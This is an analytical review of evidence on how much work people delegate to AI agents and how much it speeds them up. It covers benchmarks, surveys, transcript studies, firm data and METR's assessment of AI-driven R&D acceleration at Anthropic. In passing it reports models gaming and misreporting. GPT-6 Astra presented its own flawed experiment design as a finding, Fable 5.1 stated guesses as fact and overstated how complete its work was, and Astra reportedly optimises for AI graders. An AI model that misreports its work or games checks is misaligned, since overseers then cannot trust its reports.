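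In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. Epoch would still have rejected their work or sent it back for revision on every task. The 65% may also overstate how close the models were to doing the job, because they may have met mostly the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

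In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. It allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An engineer who read only the conclusion would have been misled, so she would also have to check the experiment's design. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from, but it put so much into its own graphic that the point was hard to see, while Epoch's designer produced a simple chart.

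Hong tested six models in November, and none met the employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general capabilities, a measure that combines scores from many benchmarks.

These results understate how much Epoch can delegate. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score on the rest could stay well below 100% even as its staff delegate more. The test is also harder than what most new employees face, because it allows a single unaided attempt, while they can ask questions and correct their work after feedback. The 11 tasks come from one research organisation, so they can't represent office work in general.

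### Checkable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Test results show a gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. The same model met only 65% of Epoch's requirements. Mantell and Stewart say the strongest models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and fell short when they had to design informative experiments or interpret results. METR's November tests showed the same pattern.

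It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, because a score of 98% in mathematics and one of 65% at Epoch are not on the same scale. The odds of success offer a rough way to compare progress. On the METR-style curve with a slope of 0.7, each doubling of the horizon roughly doubles the odds on any given task. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the odds on checkable software tasks would rise almost fivefold in eight months. In about that time, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, a sevenfold increase in the odds, though better working conditions account for some of it.

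The MIT study suggests the opposite. From spring 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, the odds of success on three- to four-hour text tasks rose from 1 to about 1.9. METR's horizon was then doubling about every 131 days, which over 15 months implies an elevenfold rise in the odds on software tasks. Inconsistent ratings may hide some of the improvement in the MIT data, but they probably don't explain the whole difference. The claim of a growing chasm therefore fits ordinary office writing better than freelance design, though no study has yet followed both with the same models and judges.

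"Open-ended" tasks can also be difficult because the work is hard to score automatically or because the goal is unclear. An animated advertisement is hard to score automatically, but the client's brief explains fairly clearly what to make. When Epoch asks for a research design, the model has to work out what would be worth learning. The fast progress on freelance projects suggests that when the goal is clear, models can improve quickly even at work that is hard to check. They may improve more slowly at working out the goal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at telling what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits Epoch's results.

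If so, an engineer can delegate some more work to an agent by stating the goal more precisely. Instead of asking for a clear refunds page, she could ask for one on which nine out of ten test customers claim a refund within two minutes. She would still need to look at the page herself, because an agent could meet that target by removing the warning that a refund also cancels the return ticket. Mowshowitz thinks Astra is especially good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, so it would be risky for the engineer to replace her own judgement with a target that only software checks.

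## Surveys and work logs: what people hand over and what they say they gain

Graded tests measure what a model can deliver, but not what engineers choose to hand over in practice. To study that, researchers can survey engineers or read the logs of their work with AI. Both methods are much cheaper than a randomised trial and don't require anyone to give up AI. But researchers don't observe the same work done without AI, so every figure for time saved depends on a guess about how long the work would otherwise have taken.

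### METR's survey of early 2026

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It found most of them through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, and its staff's professional contacts. About 70% were paid an average of $200. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. Respondents have probably thought about AI more than most engineers, and half regularly used Claude Code.

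One question asked about speed, meaning how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. The median answer was three times as long. Three other questions asked about value:

- How many months would it have taken to deliver work as valuable as last month's without AI?
- How many copies of the respondent, all without AI, would the team need to hire as a replacement?
- What fraction of the value would the respondent have produced without AI?

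The median gains in value on these questions ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold. METR expected value to rise less than speed, in line with its theory that uplift on new tasks is at least as large as uplift in value, but it was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. It gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. That person can claim to be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as fast, even if the website is worth very little.

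Answers to the value questions can be partly checked against each other. If last month's work would have taken two months without AI, then one month without AI should have produced about half the value. Respondents' answers to these two questions were moderately correlated but differed noticeably. METR removed 10 of the original 359 respondents for giving many contradictory or impossible answers. Only about a third of respondents had no such problem, and the most common one was a breakdown of working time that added up to far more than 100%.

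These checks catch careless answers but not sincere mistakes. An engineer who wrongly believes that AI doubles her output can give the same wrong answer to every question.

METR also asked the same question about other years. The median respondent recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, reported a twofold gain for March 2026 and expected a 2.5-fold gain for March 2027. METR notes that the figure for 2025 roughly matches what developers in its trial believed at that time. The match suggests that people remember their past beliefs consistently, but it doesn't show that those beliefs were right, since the developers in the trial were actually slower with AI.

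METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group it examined. They may have lowered their answers because they knew the developers in the trial had overestimated AI's help. METR leans weakly towards this explanation. If it is correct, other respondents' answers are probably too high. But METR's staff may also have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI speeds up less.

The highest answers look especially doubtful. METR examined the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described successes that seemed beyond what agents could do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

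Respondents also said what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. This is consistent with a substantial gain, but METR considers the evidence weak. METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the salaries, and some people named more than their salary. Employees also have little reason to pay for a gain that goes mostly to their employer.

### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

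Anthropic has asked its own engineers and researchers similar questions for longer, but it has changed both the questions and who it asks. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of them. About half responded to posts on internal message channels, and the rest came from a group of 207 people contacted directly, 31% of whom answered. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive with it. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a productivity gain of 20%.

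Anthropic's later surveys accompany its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. For Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 18 technical staff, mostly from Anthropic's 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, spent over two hours testing the model on their own research tasks. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic asked technical staff to compare their productivity with and without AI. METR describes this as a Slack poll of 130 people.

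| Survey | Respondents | Reported output, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 (average) |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18, mostly heavy users | 2 (median), 3.2 (average) |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 130 technical staff | About 4 (geometric mean) |

Some of the rise from 1.5 to 4 in eight months must come from the method. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire from August 2025, the highest available answer was that people got more than 100% more done in the same time. Someone who felt ten times as productive therefore had to choose the same answer as someone who felt slightly more than twice as productive, which kept the average down.

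The choice of average also matters. Suppose four engineers report multiples of 1.5, 2, 2 and 10. The median is 2, the geometric mean about 2.8 and the ordinary average about 3.9. The 18 heavy users of Claude Code could also report large gains even if colleagues who used it less saw much smaller ones. In August 2025, respondents had to give their names to their employer, which sells the product, so some may have answered more favourably.

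METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys estimate how long their current tasks would take without AI, including tasks they took on only because AI made them quick. That seems plausible, since staff in the August survey said 27% of their Claude-assisted work, including dashboards, extra documentation and small tools, would not have been done otherwise.

Anthropic estimated that a fourfold productivity gain would less than double its rate of research progress. Testing promising ideas also takes computing power, and staff don't get more of it by working faster with AI.

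### What staff say they can fully delegate

In the August 2025 questionnaire, staff also estimated what percentage of their work they could fully delegate to Claude. More than half chose the lowest option, 0–20%, although they used Claude in most of their work. Anthropic didn't define "fully delegate". Some respondents apparently counted only tasks that needed no checking, while others included tasks that needed a light check. An engineer who hands over a bug fix and spends 15 minutes reviewing it is delegating in the sense used here, but she might not have counted that task in her answer.

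In interviews with 53 of these staff, people said they handed over tasks that were easy to check, self-contained, dull or unimportant enough that poor code would do little harm. One said that a task of under ten minutes was probably not worth giving to Claude. Others kept tasks because explaining their team's code would have taken too long. These reasons correspond closely to the quantities in the delegation rule: the time to specify the work, the time to check it, and the harm from a missed failure. The exception is boredom, which the rule leaves out but which people will understandably spend some extra time to avoid.

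Staff generally kept for themselves strategic thinking and design decisions that required "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. Many said they revised this boundary as models improved.

People can report larger gains from a model without thinking it can replace them. Reported productivity roughly doubled between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, but most staff still saw the newer model as something to work with. Two of the 18 staff who tested Opus 4.5 called it nearly a complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. In a separate survey of 18 people on Mythos Preview, only one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that even these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents.

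The reported weaknesses of Mythos Preview included difficulty managing a vague, week-long task and checking its own work. Some of these weaknesses persisted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, says that staff still found the model stating as fact guesses it could easily have checked, and exaggerating how complete its work was. An engineer who hands work to such a model can't save much checking time by relying on the model's summary.

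Surveys of wider groups use looser questions and get higher estimates. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports on an Anthropic survey of about 9,700 users. About 33% thought AI could handle 30% to 60% of their tasks, 14% said 60% to 90%, and 4% said it could do their whole job. The headline overstates the result, because about half of the users put the share at 30% or more. Saying AI "could handle" a task is also a weaker claim than saying someone could fully delegate it.

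In Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, workers reported using 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor revisions. Only 6% needed no changes. Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between how much people edited and how much time they said they saved, perhaps because even a draft that needs heavy editing can replace hours of writing.

### Estimating time saved from transcripts

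Agents record everything they do, so researchers can examine the work itself instead of relying on memory. METR tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and day, the author calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI.

To measure time spent with AI, the author divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each window in which the person typed at least one message to Claude Code. Messages to several agents in the same window counted only once. If the engineer wrote to one agent at 10:02 and 10:07 and to another at 10:31, the measure would count 20 minutes. If she spent the time in between reading the first agent's changes without typing, the measure would not count it. But it would count a full ten minutes for a window in which she typed one short message and went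 to lunch.

Two models were used to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. GPT-4o summarised what the agent had done, keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then judged which parts had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the background would need to produce them. The author told GPT-5 to ignore failed and abandoned work, time spent setting up agents, and trivial bugs that the agent had introduced and then fixed.

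The author checked these estimates against 34 made by people. Four staff members estimated 26 of their own transcripts, and another estimated eight using only the resulting pull requests and the issues describing the work. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83.

The high correlation means that GPT-5 usually gave longer estimates for longer tasks, but it doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, since doubling all of them would leave the correlation unchanged. In most of the 34 cases, GPT-5's estimate was longer than the human one. The human estimates were also guesses, since nobody had done the work without AI.

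Staff members' average time savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. The author treats each factor as a soft upper bound on that person's true uplift.

Some of the work was "Cadillac tasks", which staff would not have done without AI. In the eight cases estimated from pull requests, these tasks made up about 47% of the time the work was estimated to take without AI.

GPT-5 also tended to overcount. It counted a session as a success if the person closed it without complaining. It judged each transcript separately, so it couldn't account for later sessions that undid the work or retried the same task. Its time estimates assumed a generalist engineer, but METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in and would have been faster. Several staff members estimated their own gains over a few days, and every estimate was below the factor calculated for that person.

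Staff also spend time on other things. If someone codes with Claude Code for four hours at a factor of 4 and spends another four hours in meetings, the day's output would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the factor for the whole day is 2.5.

The bound is "soft" because the transcripts leave out other AI tools. Someone who gained more from a chatbot than from Claude Code could have a total uplift above the measured factor, though the author thinks this is unlikely for these seven people. The judge's errors could also make the measured factor too low in particular cases.

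The person with the largest time savings factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once on active days, while the other six people averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. More agents can finish more work in the same ten-minute windows, but this person may also have differed in other ways or used the extra agents on less valuable tasks. METR's trials mostly had developers work on one task at a time, so their results could leave out part of the benefit of running agents in parallel.

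### How much people steer a chatbot

Seven people at an AI research organisation can't represent ordinary users. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, examined 249,834 conversations from the Claude website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. Anthropic's software labelled and grouped the conversations, so the Stanford researchers worked with group totals and never read the conversations themselves. The sample excluded Claude Code and Claude Cowork, the products people use to hand over long tasks.

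About 34% of the conversations contained no task that the software could assess. The software sorted the rest by how easily someone could undo a mistake, who would see it and how much harm it could do.

| Stakes | Share of conversations with a task | Share in which the user mainly reworked the output |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral: private and easily undone | 20% | 46% |
| Operational: internal, with moderate stakes | 24% | 49% |
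| Consequential: affects outsiders or is hard to undo | 44% | 60% |
| High stakes: irreversible or severe consequences | 12% | 52% |

Of the conversations with an assessable task, 56% were rated consequential or higher, which is about 37% of all conversations. Legal and financial guidance had the highest average stakes, and software development was in the middle. These categories measure a task's stakes, not how much of it the person handed over, so they don't by themselves show that people are delegating consequential work, as Shao and colleagues describe it. For example, someone who asks Claude what a contract clause means before calling a lawyer is working on a high-stakes task without delegating it.

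A separate measure of who led the work suggests that full delegation was uncommon. The person led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations, while Claude worked with little or no human input in 18%. Claude worked this independently in 59% of conversations about making presentations and 53% of those about converting documents between formats, but in only about 5% of those about personal medical guidance. The pattern makes sense because a badly converted document is usually easy to spot and redo.

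People were also more involved when more was at stake. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for ephemeral tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and the share in which people mainly used the output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. However, users reworked the output less often on high-stakes tasks than on consequential ones. Instead, they more often asked for explanations, in 21% of conversations compared with 11%.

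Shao and colleagues worry that this could weaken human oversight where it matters most. It could, but asking for an explanation may be what a careful person does before relying on legal or medical advice. The logs also end with the conversation, so they don't record whether the person later rewrote the document or showed it to a professional.

In about half of all conversations, something slowed the person down, such as an unclear request or a wrong answer. Both contributed in 42% of those cases, typically when Claude misread an underspecified request. People tried to fix the problem in 79% of cases. Challenging Claude's reasoning led to a productive outcome about 82% of the time, while rewording the same request worked less well. An engineer whose agent has misunderstood a fault should probably explain what is wrong with its diagnosis before rewording her request.

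The main weakness of the study is its labels. To test each measure, the researchers compared a model's labels with their own on ten conversations from a public collection. At first, only 56% agreed. They then revised the model's instructions until all the labels matched. The perfect score is weak evidence of accuracy on other conversations because they tested the final instructions on the same ten they had used to improve them. Even ten correct labels on new conversations would be consistent with a true accuracy of about 75%. The broad differences between presentations and medical advice are probably real, but a difference of a few percentage points could easily come from mislabelling.

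### How long agents run and how often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, though it has declined somewhat since mid-January.

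Running time is a poor measure of how much people hand over. If a new model does the same job in 20 minutes instead of 40, its turns get shorter even though the engineer has delegated just as much work. The number of users also doubled between January and mid-February, and many of the newcomers presumably began with small tasks. Anthropic suggests this as one reason for the later decline in turn length, and another is that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more limited tasks at work.

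By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

These two trends fit together if experienced users stop checking every step and watch for problems instead. Someone who approves every edit can refuse a bad one, but someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical background or a correction (32% of cases). In 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. More interruptions could mean closer attention, but experienced users may also be giving Claude harder tasks that go wrong more often.

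Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. This may save engineers from watching for every misunderstanding, although Anthropic could not tell whether Claude asked at the right moments.

Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents built by its customers. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Claude labelled the actions and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so the true shares with human involvement are probably lower.

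Anthropic infers from the Claude Code data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more independence than people give them. That may be true, but the length of turns is weak evidence for it. The median turn lasts 45 seconds largely because many requests are small, and an engineer who asks for a two-line fix isn't denying the model independence it could handle. Anthropic also mentions Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, but that measure doesn't include the effort of checking the work or the harm from missed failures.

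### New models or new habits

People handed over more work to Claude Code during 2025, according to Anthropic's logs. In a sample of 200,000 transcripts of its staff's work, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 in February to 21.2 in August. Human messages fell from an average of 6.2 to 4.1 per transcript. New features grew from 14% to 37% of the work, and design and planning from 1% to 10%. Anthropic also reports that from August to December, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

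Better models probably help explain why staff intervened less and the agent succeeded twice as often on hard tasks. Greater trust alone would reduce interventions, but we wouldn't expect it to double the agent's success rate. However, staff were also learning to describe tasks better, and Anthropic was improving the software around the model. Most of the 18 staff who tested Opus 4.5 said they would rather lose access to that model than to Claude Code, presumably because they could still use Claude Code with an earlier model.

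Anthropic's main evidence that habit affects how long agents run is that the longest running times grew smoothly across model releases. If model ability alone determined running times, a release should have caused a sudden increase. This shows that ability is not the only factor, but not that it matters little. Users don't all switch to a new model on the same day, and they may be slow to revise their opinion of a model, as participants were in the study by Biswas and colleagues. A sudden improvement could therefore produce a gradual rise in what people hand over.

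A similar problem affects the increase in automatic approval with experience, although it looks like stronger evidence of habit. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and those who reached 750 sessions had often moved to a newer model than the one they started with. They may also have been more willing to trust Claude from the beginning, and some may have discovered the setting that turns on automatic approval only after many sessions.

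A better comparison would hold experience constant. Anthropic could compare people whose first 50 sessions came just before a release with people whose first 50 came just after it. If those who started with the newer model let it run on its own more often, the model would be the likelier cause. Habit would be the likelier cause if both groups started at about the same level and then became equally trusting over the following months. Following the same people would also show how much of the difference comes from less enthusiastic users dropping out.

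On present evidence, a new model probably expands what people could hand over, while experience determines how soon they do it. This would explain why Hua found almost no change in the tasks developers gave to Claude Code in the first week after an upgrade, while Anthropic found large changes over six months. It also means surveys and logs from the weeks after a release will tend to understate how much that release eventually expands what people hand over.

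### Tasks that never reach the logs

All these logs leave out the tasks that people never tried to hand over. METR points out that people mostly use AI where they expect it to succeed, so a high success rate in transcripts is weak evidence of how well AI would do the rest of their work. Suppose an engineer has 100 tasks and hands over 40, of which the agent completes 36. Her logs show a 90% success rate regardless of how the agent would have done on the other 60. If it would have completed 80% of them, she is being far too cautious, and if it would have completed 20%, she has chosen well.

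The omission also makes it hard to follow the boundary over time. Suppose a newer model completes 38 of the same 40 tasks, and the engineer starts handing over 30 harder ones, of which it completes 21. The newer model completes 59 tasks and the older one completed 36, but the success rate in her logs falls from 90% to 84%. Someone who looked only at the success rate would think the newer model was worse.

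Surveys can fill part of the gap by asking what people keep for themselves, as Anthropic did in its interviews. But the answers reflect where people think the model would fail, and those people may not have given it such tasks for several releases. An engineer who last let an agent work on the card-payment code in 2025 might still cite the mistakes it made then as her reason for doing that work herself. To find out whether she is still right, she would have to give a current model some of those tasks in a copy of the system that can't charge anyone's card.

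## Evidence from whole organisations: software firms and an AI laboratory

Even an engineer who knows exactly what to hand over to an agent helps her company only if the extra work reaches its customers. After an agent fixes the midnight booking bug, a colleague still has to review the change and someone has to release it. Researchers have to measure what the whole organisation delivers to find out how much of an engineer's gain remains after these steps. Two studies from 2026 attempted this, one with hundreds of firms that employ software engineers and the other inside Anthropic.

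### Firms that adopted AI at different times

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from Jellyfish, a company whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The records cover about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. An event might be a saved change to code, a calendar meeting, or an entry in Jira, which teams use to track bugs and features. Jellyfish also tracks the use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, so Chen and Stratton could follow work from the first lines of code to its release and see what changed when a firm adopted AI.

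They used a staggered version of difference-in-differences, the method Hua applied to the Fable 5 outage. Firms adopt AI on different dates, so a firm that has adopted it can be compared with one that hasn't yet. Suppose the ticket company starts using agents in March and a hotel-booking firm starts in September. By summer, the ticket company's weekly pull requests have risen from 100 to 130 and the hotel firm's from 100 to 107. The hotel firm's rise of 7 presumably reflects things that affected both firms, so the estimated effect of the agents is the remaining 23. The staggered design combines many such comparisons across different adoption dates.

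This works only if the two firms would otherwise have changed alike. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long each firm takes to complete security checks, legal approval and pilots, which has little to do with how fast it is growing. That is plausible for many firms, but a firm planning a big new product might rush the approval, and the estimated effect of AI would then include some of the growth due to the product. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of Copilot and hiring, instead compares firms whose contract reviews with GitHub came earlier with firms whose reviews came later. Firms probably have less reason to time these reviews around their plans.

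| Outcome | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, could be chance | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes to code) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, could be chance | +23% |
| Jira issues and whole projects completed | Small rise, could be chance | Small rise, could be chance; more than 12% ruled out |
| Employment | No significant change | No significant change |

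Agents clearly increased the amount of code, but Chen and Stratton could not detect any increase in finished work. At best, about half of the extra pull requests turned into extra output.

Some people at a firm don't use a tool even after the firm adopts it, so these gains are smaller than those of individual users. But engineers who don't use agents dilute the gain in finished work as much as the gain in code, so they can't explain the gap between the two.

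Teams might also have started tackling bigger issues, so a flat count could hide real growth. Chen and Stratton checked this by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average predicted length didn't change. The count still doesn't measure whether the fixes got better. It also leaves out small tools that engineers build for themselves and don't list in Jira, and some of the extra code may have gone into those.

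The employment result is less informative about engineers than about total staff. For agents, the estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in its engineers. A finding of no change could also combine two opposite effects. As *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* points out, a firm needs fewer people to produce the same software when they work faster, but more people if it decides to produce more. Since these firms finished little or no extra work and kept about the same number of people, much of the time agents saved probably went into writing and reviewing more code.

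### How review holds work back

After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Chen and Stratton explain this with a model in which AI affects the amount and quality of code engineers write. There are more reviews to do when engineers write more code, and each review takes more work if the code is worse.

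Some invented numbers show how the two combine. Suppose reviewers at the ticket company have 60 hours a week, each review takes half an hour, and 20% of changes need a second review. They can handle 100 changes a week. If agents raise the number of changes to 123, reviewing them all would take 74 hours, so the company still merges only 100 and the queue grows by 23 every week. If the agents' code is also less tidy, so that 40% of changes need a second review, the same 60 hours cover only 86 changes, fewer than the company delivered before its engineers had agents.

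Amdahl's law predicts a larger gain, because it assumes that the steps AI doesn't speed up take as long as before, whereas here they take longer. The firms in the study avoided an outright loss, perhaps because their reviewers had spare time or cut back on their own coding.

The bottleneck looks fairly easy to relieve, at least on paper. In the example, reviewing all 123 changes at the higher revision rate would take 86 hours, so the company needs 26 more hours of review a week, which is less than one full-time engineer would provide. Better code from the agents would help, since cutting second reviews from 40% back to 20% would save 12 of those hours. The company could also let software do some of the reviewing.

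*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a firm that took this last route after its management demanded that output double. The number of pull requests merged per developer rose by about 12% when developers started using AI and reached 1.5 times the old rate after ten months. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. Automated review covered more changes than human review did, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. The rates of reverts and later fixes stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring.

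Developers at this firm chose how heavily to use AI, so the heaviest users may have differed from the rest in other ways. The study also counted merged changes rather than finished features, and merged changes rose at Chen and Stratton's firms too. Still, the study suggests that the full effect of agents may take most of a year to appear. Claude Code came out in February 2025, so Chen and Stratton's data include at most 13 months of its use at any firm, and none of that use was with Fable 5.

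### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Human review has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which has far more code to review. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude had written more than 80% of merged code by May. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that people had missed and that later caused incidents on the Claude website.

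Anthropic concedes that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculates that the rise still implies that researchers are more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and agents may well write less concise code. A laboratory's main product is its models, so a better test is whether they improve faster.

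METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, tried to answer that. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees working inside the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The scores included those of unreleased models, though Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

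METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's general capabilities index.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
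|---|---|
| METR's main calculation from Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offers two possible explanations for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The estimate also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

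Such a jump could occur without AI's help with research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that the model may have been larger than the trend in training compute would predict. If so, progress could slow again. But METR, which had access to the private figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

METR's best guess is that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. It thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. If METR is right about the cause, the acceleration comes mainly from researchers working with AI rather than from AI working alone.

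Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its own index had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. AI agents could barely do research then, so a change in training methods can nearly double the pace of progress without them. Readers would need to see METR's reasons for attributing the new acceleration to AI to judge whether it had a similar cause instead.

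### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR also says that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the uncertainty.

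Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that a member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Outsiders have to take the attribution to AI largely on trust, though none of this suggests that the estimate of 2 is wrong.

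*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, an example of how much can depend on what a company publishes. In the public version, Anthropic described a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just under 2. It considered a higher figure plausible but thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

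The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. A company that wants advance warning should probably act well before its central estimate reaches the threshold.

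The August evidence was at least better than February's. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the company's earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and badly framed staff survey.

### Research tasks by level of automation

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also tracks how much of the company's AI research and development AI does, a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Its chart shows the percentage of tasks at each level of automation over time. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Claude led 26% of the work as of September 2026. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead most research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

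A share of tasks is hard to convert into a speed-up. If the 26% of tasks that Claude leads took no human time and all tasks were equally long, the remaining 74% would limit researchers to 1.35 times their old speed. The actual gain could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if Claude leads some tasks that nobody would have done before. Extending the trend also assumes that the last quarter of the work will be no harder to automate than the first, which seems unlikely if people hand over the easiest tasks first.

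### Why doubling the pace takes more than doubling productivity

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, infer from METR's figures that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Their figure follows from METR's two estimates, because 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Taking 80% of the added speed instead would give 1.8.

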